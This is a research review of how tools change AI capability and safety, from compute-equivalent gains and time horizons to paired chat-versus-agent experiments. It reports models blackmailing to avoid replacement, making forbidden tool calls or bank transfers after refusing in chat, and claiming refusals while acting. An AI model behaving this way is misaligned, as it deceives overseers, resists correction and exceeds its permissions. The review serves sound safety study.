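Commenters mostly objected to the fourth reason. One argued that a person could technically remain in the loop without making much difference. The same commenter imagined a government or company that had profited from every previous upgrade to its AI. It would insist that the system was still narrow if told that the next upgrade would cross the line, especially if a competitor was close behind. Another commenter expected an unrestricted agent always to outperform a person working with an oracle, so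 that any agreement would eventually fail. Byrnes conceded that his comparison was moot if neither kind of coordination was possible. In 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

### What has happened since

The technical barrier in Byrnes's third reason turned out to be low for language models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoGPT, a scaffold that prompts GPT-4 to list subtasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out. AutoGPT was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023. Its agents were crude, but building them took only an ordinary program and access to a model that anyone could rent.

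A strict version of Byrnes's bright-line rule would also sacrifice more capability now than it once did. His oracle would probably have had no internet connection, but the best results in the paired experiments on Lean proofs and unfamiliar programming languages came from models that could look things up and run code. The rule would exclude that tool use along with the dangerous actions.

Gwern correctly predicted that companies would build and sell agents. The essay also expected passively trained systems to fall behind in intelligence. That prediction did less well at first, because OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) got its abilities from passive training, by predicting a fixed body of text. A later footnote records Gwern's surprise at how well GPT-3 could imitate agents without being trained to take actions.

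Reinforcement learning then became more important. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which the original GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The best available score rose by about 0.35 a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterward. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. This fits Gwern's view that practice with feedback makes models more intelligent. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the estimated date of the acceleration is some months before the first reasoning models, and the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

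Even if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, a reasoning model can reason without tools. A system that only answers questions can therefore get the same benefit if its developers are willing to train it on outcomes, though Scientist AI's developers are not willing to do so.

### Measuring a gain in training compute

Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain for tools and other "post-training enhancements", by which they mean anything that improves a model after its main training. Its calculation has four steps:

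1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute that also has the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

One estimate of what tool use adds comes from Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and learning to use the tools added about 0.1 percent to that. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, but Toolformer beat it on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Matching Toolformer's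 results on those tests without tools would therefore have taken more than 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer used.

The gain was much smaller on other tests, and some enhancements without any tools did just as well.

| Enhancement | Task | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 |
| Toolformer | Question answering | More than 7 |
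| Toolformer | Translation | 1 (no gain) |
| Retrieval of similar text | Predicting text in the Wikitext103 dataset | 43 |
| Retrieval of similar text | Two other language tests | Almost none |
| Reasoning step by step, no tools | Two sets of mathematics problems | About 9 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers, no tools | Mathematics word problems | More than 26 |

These figures come from older models that are very weak by current standards. A calculator helped Toolformer avoid arithmetic errors that current models rarely make, though they still fail at longer calculations.

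The estimates were also rough when Davidson and colleagues made them. All their numbers came from other papers, by researchers who had reasons to choose tests that made their methods look good. Toolformer and GPT-3 came from different families of models, so tools weren't the only difference between them. Some of the larger models in the survey had too little training for their size, so extra compute seemed to achieve less than it should have. This exaggerated the gain from the enhancement. The gain from an enhancement can also vary with scale.

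Davidson and colleagues give a gain of about 13 for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a browser. The figure comes from comparing training on more human demonstrations with using a larger model. It shows that learning to browse well is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much the browser itself added.

If tools raise a model's score on one test as much as 20 times as much training would, the two gains are "equivalent" only on that test. The extra training would be much more useful overall because it would improve the model at almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic.

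For agents, the third step often fails completely. If no model can do a task without tools, no matter how long it is trained, there is no *C*′ to estimate. The Lean results from *AutoformBench* are a borderline case. GPT-5.6 Sol solved very few of the tasks without tools, and nobody knows how much more training it would need to match its score with tools in a single attempt.

Extrapolating from benchmark scores can quickly give strange results. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from LATS, a search method, on the question-answering test HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on this test, with roughly ten times the training compute. LATS scored 71, compared with 32 for ReAct, an earlier agent method. If every 15 points requires ten times the compute, the 39-point difference is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The estimate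 relies on a line through two points, and Davidson and colleagues call it very uncertain. It also compares two agents, so it doesn't measure what an agent adds over an oracle.

### Converting compute into months

A gain in compute is easier to picture as time, because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. If that requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year, a gain of *G* is worth

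12 × ln(*G*)/ln(*r*) months.

Ho and colleagues put *r* at about 6. At that rate, an answer-only developer could expect to reach the tool-using model's present score in about 11 months if the gain from tools is 5, and in about 20 months if it is 20. These delays apply only to the tasks where someone measured the gain. On translation, where Toolformer gained nothing, the delay would be zero.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Llama models, and their results ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an older range of 2 to 6.

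| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Value of a gain of 5 | Value of a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 28 months | 52 months |
| 6 times | 11 months | 20 months |
| 20 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 5 months | 9 months |

These figures also assume that training compute stays fixed, but it has grown. In Ho and colleagues' model, a system's capability score is *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *b* represents the quality of its algorithms, and *k* averages 0.168. A gain of 20 therefore adds 0.168 × ln(20), or about 0.50, to the score. Better algorithms alone added about 0.30 a year, which gives the figure of 20 months. But companies were also spending more on compute, so the best score rose by 0.55 a year. At that rate, a gain of 20 was worth about 11 months of progress, and a gain of 5 about 6 months.

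Applying one yearly rate to models of every size may also be a mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to replacing an older type of network with the transformer and to better balancing model size and training data. The benefit of both changes depends on scale, so a small model like Toolformer may have gained much less per year than the largest ones.

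Ho and colleagues use a score from tests of finished models, so their yearly rate already includes some improvements made after the main training. Using that rate to measure one such improvement is slightly circular. The conversion can show that a gain of 20 was worth months or a few years rather than a decade, but the exact number is not very reliable.

### Forecasting future gains

Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the AI risk organization SaferAI, extended Davidson and colleagues' analysis to try to estimate how fast such gains are growing. They did this because once someone steals a model or releases its weights, other people can keep adding tools and scaffolds to it, so an assessment of its risks needs to include abilities it doesn't have yet.

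They made "very rough estimates" and concluded that the data was insufficient. They warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork and said they were publishing it to get feedback before experiments.

Davidson and colleagues were most uncertain about how enhancements combine. Suppose a search tool, a code runner and a better scaffold each have a gain of 5. If they help with entirely different parts of a task, the gains might multiply to 125, worth about 32 months at a rate of 6. If all three mostly fix the same mistakes, the total might stay near 5, or 11 months. They suspected diminishing returns but had too few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together. The *AutoformBench* results support this for one pair of tools, since removing only the code runner did little harm as long as the model could still build the project.

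Eli and Joel also doubted that average gains on ordinary benchmarks help much in assessing danger, and wanted direct tests of dangerous abilities. A tool that adds little on average could matter a great deal for one harmful task.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements contribute a further threefold improvement per year. This estimate covers prompting, synthetic data and ways of choosing between answers as well as tools, and nobody has published a breakdown. The paper also notes that nearly all the enhancements with published estimates date from 2022 and 2023, which is a very short period from which to draw a trend.

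### Time horizons and compute budgets

Much better data exists on how capable agents are overall. The evaluation organization METR summarizes it as a time horizon. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, testers first record how long skilled people take to finish each of a set of tasks. They then fit a curve to an AI model's successes and failures,

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, since it may finish in minutes.

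*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months. The update added tasks that take people far longer and found some abilities still improving exponentially. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that models would complete 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. The best model managed about five hours when the forecast was made, and the forecaster soon decided that 24 was too low.

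METR's estimates depend on which tasks it includes. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Progress is slower where results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

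Horizons also don't translate directly into labor saved. METR (2026) points out in a separate note that estimating labor saved would require measuring the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

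Time horizons don't measure how much tools contribute. METR tests models as agents, so when a new model does better, the improvement may come from its pretraining, from practice with tools, or from a better scaffold. Separating out the effect of tools would require testing the same model on the same tasks without them, but many software tasks require changing files, so a model without tools would fail them by definition.

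The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how agents' scores also depend on the amount of computing they may use during a task. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI kept the models the same and raised the limit on the tokens they could process. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon on its cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. This horizon uses an 80 percent success rate, so it isn't directly comparable with METR's 50 percent horizons. No model could finish a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

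That sevenfold increase doesn't measure what tools add either, because the agents had tools at both limits. But newer models gained more from a larger budget, and the fitted trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A comparison that stops an agent early will therefore underestimate what tools add, especially for the newest models.

AISI also found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of health-related questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. This fits the Lean experiments, where models with a large budget but no way to check their proofs solved almost nothing. Tools and computing each seem to make the other more useful, so a single number probably can't represent what tools add.

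### Can systems without agency compete?

Experts writing on this in 2025 and 2026 tend to separate what is possible from what companies will build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes very high intelligence without agency as theoretically possible and names oracles and Scientist AI as examples. The report still predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous agents, because human oversight is slow and costly.

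The report is less clear about whether an oracle could reach the same level of intelligence. Elsewhere it suggests that going far beyond human ability may require systems that form new concepts from raw sensor data and test them by interacting with the physical world. This is similar to Gwern's argument about experiments. The report also repeats the older concern that an oracle whose answers affect the world is already a limited agent whose only action is producing text.

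Competition is a reason to expect companies to build agents. If agents are more profitable or more powerful in some uses, organizations that adopt them will grow at the expense of those that don't, whatever anyone thinks of the risks. Genewein and colleagues extend this argument to countries, where rivalry favors any technology that increases power. Grey and Segerie describe the same pressure from the side of a company buying AI, which wants higher customer satisfaction and would find that a system that only sends the emails it is told to send does only a small part of the work of improving it. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favors more agentic systems and treat this as a reason to change course.

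The argument is convincing that there is pressure to move from tools to agents, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure is. That depends on how much better an agent performs than a person with a good oracle, which the available experiments haven't measured. Gwern allowed that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow adoption. The essay's reading list also includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that specialized tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The refund example suggests that Gwern and Drexler could both be right in different industries, with agents taking over work where a minute's delay matters and tools remaining in use where mistakes do serious damage and decisions are slow anyway.

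No survey seems to have asked experts directly whether non-agentic systems can keep up with agentic ones. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on emerging technologies, came closest with *AI Pathways*, which includes a detailed scenario for a future built on tool AI. Nearly every expert interviewed for the scenario preferred such a future, at least for the near term. The group was small and hand-picked, and Foresight asked what they wanted rather than what they expected. In the discussion of the project, Foresight said people saw tool AI mostly as an interim arrangement that would keep the option of building more general systems later.

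A commenter reported that only one of 39 people in an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum voted to ban AI agents. The commenter noted that the question implied a permanent ban and that a temporary one might have received more votes. People could also vote against a ban for opposite reasons, because they expect tools to compete well enough without one or because they think agents are too valuable to give up.

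## Experiments on how tools change a model's safety behavior

Tools that make a model more capable may also make it less careful. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and usually measure success by the refusal rate, the share of such requests that a model declines. Since 2025, several research groups have tested the same model as a chatbot and as an agent on the same harmful requests, and they generally found that the agent refuses less often. The drop in refusal rate ranges from about 2 percentage points to more than 80, depending on the model, the tools and, to a worrying degree, how researchers score the responses.

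### Requests that models refuse in chat

For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request appears in three versions. The first is an ordinary chat message, the second gives the model five tools, such as one that changes a student's grade, and the third offers the same tools but adds pressure to comply. The researchers tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

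Each tool has a fixed rule that flags unsafe calls, such as those that ask for protected data or lack a required authorization. The experiment recorded the calls without carrying them out. The rules also flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs with tools, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the results.

The main measure, which the paper calls conditioned divergence, is

(requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat).

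Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary prompting, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those, a divergence of 52 percent.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary prompt | Divergence, added pressure | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests (ordinary prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
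| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 17% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Llama and Qwen refuse almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence is more than twice as high, a difference that a chat test would not have revealed. Command R7B's low divergence is less impressive than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama.

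Divergence counts only changes for the worse, so it leaves out requests that a model accepted in chat but handled safely with tools. Command R7B failed to refuse 33 percent of harmful requests in chat, yet made unsafe calls on only 11 percent with tools. These two figures aren't directly comparable, since a model that makes no unsafe call may still write a harmful answer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) scored both tool calls and written answers. In an extreme case, Mistral-7B fetched a web page for just 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but 67.2 percent of its responses were harmful, because it answered most of the others from memory. The results from *Behavior Beyond Text* therefore show that a refusal in chat is a poor guarantee of safe action, but not that tools increase the total amount of harm.

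### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful chat requests and for harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". The further a prompt's activations lie along that direction, the stronger its refusal signal.

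With tools, the signal weakened in every model except Llama. In all five models, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The researchers set the signal in each tool run back to its value in the matching chat. This eliminated 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models and 90 percent in Gemma, which suggests that the weaker signal was not the whole cause. Most of the improvement came from models making no call at all, and 80 to 96 percent of the calls they still made were unsafe. Strengthening the signal in Qwen as much as possible while keeping its output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54 to 24 percent of harmful prompts, but also reduced tool use on harmless prompts from 66 to 48 percent.

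The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than it affects how safely the model acts. The name "refusal direction" also fits poorly, because removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

The experiment's designers acknowledge another limit. Unlike the chat prompts, the prompts with tools mention specific tools, so the wording changes along with the tools. The results don't show how much of the divergence comes from each.

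### Refusals also fall with read-only tools

The evidence suggests that read-only tools weaken refusals, as well as state-changing tools. A developer therefore probably can't avoid this loss by providing only read-only tools, even though those tools were enough for most of the gains measured in the capability experiments.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that accept both images and text. They asked each model harmful questions about pictures, with and without four tools that label objects, zoom in, read text and run code in an isolated workspace. All 11 models refused less often with tools, on all three sets of questions.

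| Model | Failed to refuse, no tools | Failed to refuse, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

The average increase was 5.7 points. This is much smaller than the divergence in *Behavior Beyond Text*, but the denominator here is every harmful request, unlike in that paper, and improvements offset losses. The result also covers leading proprietary models, which the other paired experiments mostly leave out.

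Takehi and colleagues then checked whether their own prompts had caused the increase. Tools raised failures in the five proprietary models by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and by 4.2 points with the longer prompt from the main experiment. A commercial version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools failed 48.2 percent of the time, compared with 33.1 percent for the ordinary version. In another test, the models failed about as often with a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture unchanged (34.2 percent) as with a real one (34.0 percent), so the tool's output apparently made little difference.

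Text search has a similar effect. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave four small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini access to Wikipedia or web search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini refused 96 percent without search, 85 percent with Wikipedia, and 85 or 89 percent with web search, depending on the scaffold. A small Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 96 percent to 68 percent with Wikipedia and to as low as 55 percent with web search.

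Yu and colleagues used a small Llama model to test whether more searching makes a model less safe, as it would if the search tool were simply bringing in bad material. A single retrieved document caused most of the loss in safety, and up to four rounds of searching with ten documents each added little further loss. Better searches didn't make the model less safe either. But the agents were also instructed to search and then answer, while the plain chatbot was not, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the instructions.

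*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team as *Before Retrieval Begins*, comes closer. It tested eight open-weight models by giving them the same web page in different ways, and another model scored each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched it with a tool. The difference is small, and three of the eight models were slightly less safe with the pasted page. Even relevant pages that opposed the harmful activity, for example by warning about its risks, raised harmful compliance by an average of 25 percent over having no page.

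These results complicate the case for read-only tools as a safe middle ground. A model with only these tools can't send a payment, but it may be more likely to explain something it would otherwise decline to discuss.

### Bank transfers and a missing comparison

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tests models in a simulated bank that forbids transfers above $1,000 and forbids splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. The requests are ordinary business, and some are presented as internal corrections or emergencies. With access to a transfer tool, Llama 3.1 broke the rules in up to 85 percent of cases and Mistral 7B in up to 76 percent.

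The rise from 0 to 85 percent does not measure how tools affect the model's willingness to break a rule, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a prohibited transfer. The abstract contrasts these rates with "perfect compliance" in text-only settings, but according to the paper, such violations are "not applicable by design" in that condition. Comparing an agent that can issue refunds with an oracle that can't has the same problem.

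Without tools, the researchers could measure only bad advice. Mistral 7B gave answers that violated the policy on 18 percent of the requests requiring arithmetic and 18 percent of those presented as emergencies. With tools, it violated the policy on 57 percent of the arithmetic requests and still 18 percent of the emergency requests. The increase on arithmetic requests may be real, but advice and transfers have different scoring rules.

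A fairer test would ask the chatbot to write out the exact transfer it would make, then apply the same rule to that text and to the agent's calls. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) suggests another missing condition, in which the model can see the tools but is told to reply in ordinary conversation.

The paper's argument about guardrails has a similar flaw. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82 percent of runs where the bank blocked violations, and completed one in 41 percent of runs where the bank allowed them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley attribute the difference to enforcement, but the lower figure comes from the runs without enforcement, so blocked transfers can't explain why it is lower.

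The models are also old. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Even in the baseline cases, Llama broke the transfer rules 63 percent of the time. The experiment gives a clear example of a model stating the limit correctly in chat and then, with a tool, making two $1,000 transfers to move $2,000, but it provides little evidence of how often a current model would do this.

Newer models can also refuse a request in text while attempting the forbidden action through a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools and requests involving sensitive records. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 wrote 266 refusals and also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79 percent). Claude's rate under the same prompt was 7 percent.

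Every run in this experiment offered tools, so it measures whether a model's words match its actions. It doesn't compare chat with tool use, although some later papers cite it that way. The scoring uses the model's final message, after all tool calls have ended, so a model scored as contradictory may have opened a file, found private records in it and then declined to share them. Cartagena and Teixeira doubt that this explains most cases, because under the safest prompt 76 percent of the contradictory runs contained just one forbidden call. But a model that opened one file and then refused would also have made just one forbidden call. Opening the file may still violate a privacy rule, but it is a different failure from announcing a refusal and exporting the data anyway.

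### Why would tools weaken refusals?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why a model may refuse harmful requests less often when it has tools. Safety training may teach a model to write refusals without teaching it to withhold actions. Tools also lengthen the context and change its form, so the harmful request may have less influence on the model's response. And a model that has started a task may tend to finish it.

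Rodríguez and colleagues separated some of these influences in eight open-weight models. They used AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents, and changed the setting one step at a time. The table gives the refusal rates for four of the models.

| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
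| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Telling a model to behave as an agent had little effect when it had no tools. Refusals dropped in all eight models once the tools were visible, even though the prompt asked for a reply in prose, and dropped further when the prompt told the model to act. Pressure to act therefore contributes to the drop but isn't necessary for it. *Behavior Beyond Text* is consistent with this, since its added pressure raised divergence in only two of five models.

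Another AI model judged the written answers in the first two conditions, while in the last two a program checked for calls to the functions that the harmful task required. This change in measure happens at the same step where refusals start to fall. It isn't clear which way any resulting error would run, because the program could miss a harmful answer in prose but could also count a harmless exploratory call as compliance.

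Prompt length alone is a weak explanation for how tools change safety behavior. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a refusal signal learned from chat separated harmful requests from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the signal in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.927 in chat. Padding the prompt with harmless text to about the length of an agent's prompt lowered the score only to 0.916, while adding the actual tool descriptions lowered it to 0.740.

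The format of the tool descriptions seems to matter more than their meaning. Scaffolds normally list tools in a structured notation with nested fields and data types. The score recovered to 0.885 when Pan and colleagues rewrote the same information as plain text, but stayed low, at 0.776, when they kept the notation and replaced the meaningful words with invented ones. Two other models showed a similar pattern. These scores measure internal signals rather than refusals, but a further test connected the two. Counteracting the format's effect inside Llama raised its refusal rate on harmful agent requests from 5 to 47.5 percent. A stronger correction mostly produced unusable output.

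The researchers suggest that training on tool use has taught models to treat this notation as a cue to act. That would combine the training and context explanations, though nobody has traced the effect to particular training data.

If models learn to refuse only in words, more training on written refusals shouldn't change their tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues trained seven small models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved a tool. In three models, harmful calls to a web-page reader fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the reader on at least 95 percent of harmless requests. The other four models lost some or all of their ability to use the tool normally, so their results are less useful. This is a pilot with one training run per model, but it shows that text training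 can carry over to actions.

Tools also seem to raise the level of harmfulness at which models refuse, rather than just making them worse at detecting harm. Rodríguez and colleagues found that a measure of harmfulness learned from chat still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well when tools were present. At the same internal level of harmfulness, the models refused less often with tools, and the gap was widest for requests that registered as only mildly harmful.

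A growing context may also weaken refusals during long tasks. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, Takehi and colleagues found that failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose. They suggest that the results of those calls bury the original request. But a model that has decided to refuse has no reason to keep calling tools, so the failure to refuse may cause the extra calls. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures in every model, which is stronger evidence for their explanation.

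The experiments best support the explanation that tools change a model's safety behavior by changing its context, especially through the tools' format. Training probably explains why that context has this effect, and instructions to act make the effect larger.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add safety instructions to the system prompt. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, these cut Gemma's divergence from 25 to 3 percent but Qwen's only from 63 to 39 percent. In *Mind the GAP*, they increased the share of runs without a forbidden call, which rose from 31 to 73 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 80 to 95 percent for Claude. In the 2025 retrieval study, safety instructions lowered GPT-4o mini's refusal rate with Wikipedia from 85 to 76 percent on one test, but they helped in most other cases.

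Changing when the model sees the request makes it slightly safer. Repeating the request before the answer reduced refusal failures by an average of 7.6 percent in the image experiments. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, the models first fetched a page in response to a neutral instruction and then received the harmful request. This lowered the average harmfulness score from 2.66 to 2.44, about the same as pasting the page into the prompt.

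The largest improvement came from separating the safety decision from the action. Pan and colleagues had each model first judge requests using plain-text tool descriptions, and passed on to the normal agent only the requests it judged safe. Across four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and a Gemini model, the average refusal rate on AgentHarm rose from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. With the usual structured descriptions, the same check raised the rate to only 45.0 percent. Accuracy on a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks also rose, from 60.9 to 79.6 percent, so the models weren't just refusing everything.

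Blocking prohibited calls limits the damage without changing the model. In *Mind the GAP*, blocking reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, but the models attempted prohibited calls about as often as before. This is a reason to test permission layers separately from the models they restrict.

### Harm that nobody requested

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would choose harmful actions to pursue a goal, unlike refusal tests, in which a user asks for something harmful. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business objective and access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. When Anthropic removed both the planned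 replacement and the conflict with the model's objective, blackmail attempts almost disappeared.

Soares's argument about long tasks predicts something like this, since the models treated their replacement as an obstacle. But the scenario left them few other ways to avoid replacement, and it put the compromising information where they would easily find it. In a version where Claude Opus 4 could state whether it believed the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and their rates may not hold for current ones.

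Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, reran the blackmail scenario with ten models and let them report concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from 38.7 to 1.2 percent. Much of the original behavior therefore depended on the lack of a legitimate alternative.

Neither simulation included an answer-only version of the same model, so neither shows that tools created the motive. The email tool clearly gave the model the means to act on it, since an oracle with the same goal and information could still write a threat but couldn't send it.

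## What deployed agents show, alone and exchanging information

Anthropic's blackmail scenario used fictional companies, but real companies have been connecting language models to tools since 2023. Their product decisions, usage records and accidents provide evidence from settings with real money and data. Nobody has randomly given some users an oracle and others an agent, though, so this evidence can show what people did with agents but not what they would have done with answers alone.

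### From chat to action

ChatGPT could only write replies when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, including a web browser and an isolated workspace for running code. Anthropic gave developers a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer by examining screenshots, moving a cursor and typing. OpenAI released Operator, which filled in web forms and placed orders, in January 2025. The next month, Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own computer.

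Developers released agents before the agents could match people. Zhu and Cai note that in the original 2024 study of OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the best AI configuration succeeded less than 12.2 percent of the time, while people succeeded 72.4 percent of the time. Anthropic released computer control that same year. This fits Gwern's argument that firms may adopt a cheap or fast AI even where it is worse than a person.

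Adding tools also became much easier. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting scaffolds to outside tools. A small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, which any agent that supports the protocol can call. Users sometimes added tools before the large developers did. According to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an unofficial connection to Google Calendar appeared online on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chat product in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to its product in August.

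*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, 24 of which first appeared or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. The index rates them on the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed. Chat assistants mostly operate at the lower three levels, taking a set of actions and then waiting for the next message. Browser agents operate at the top two, and users of Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet can't easily step in until the agent has finished. On business platforms, a person sets up the agent in detail, but a new email or a change in a database may then start it with nobody watching.

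One product can cover most of this range, acting as an oracle or an agent depending on the request. ChatGPT's agent answers questions and operates websites from the same chat window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

Developers have since begun to extend agents' access to physical equipment. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, which Zhu and Cai describe as a proposed common layer that agents could use to find and operate programmable devices.

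### Reading and changing

Stein classified 177,436 tools that developers published for MCP between November 2024 and February 2026 into three types. Perception tools fetch information, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
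| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

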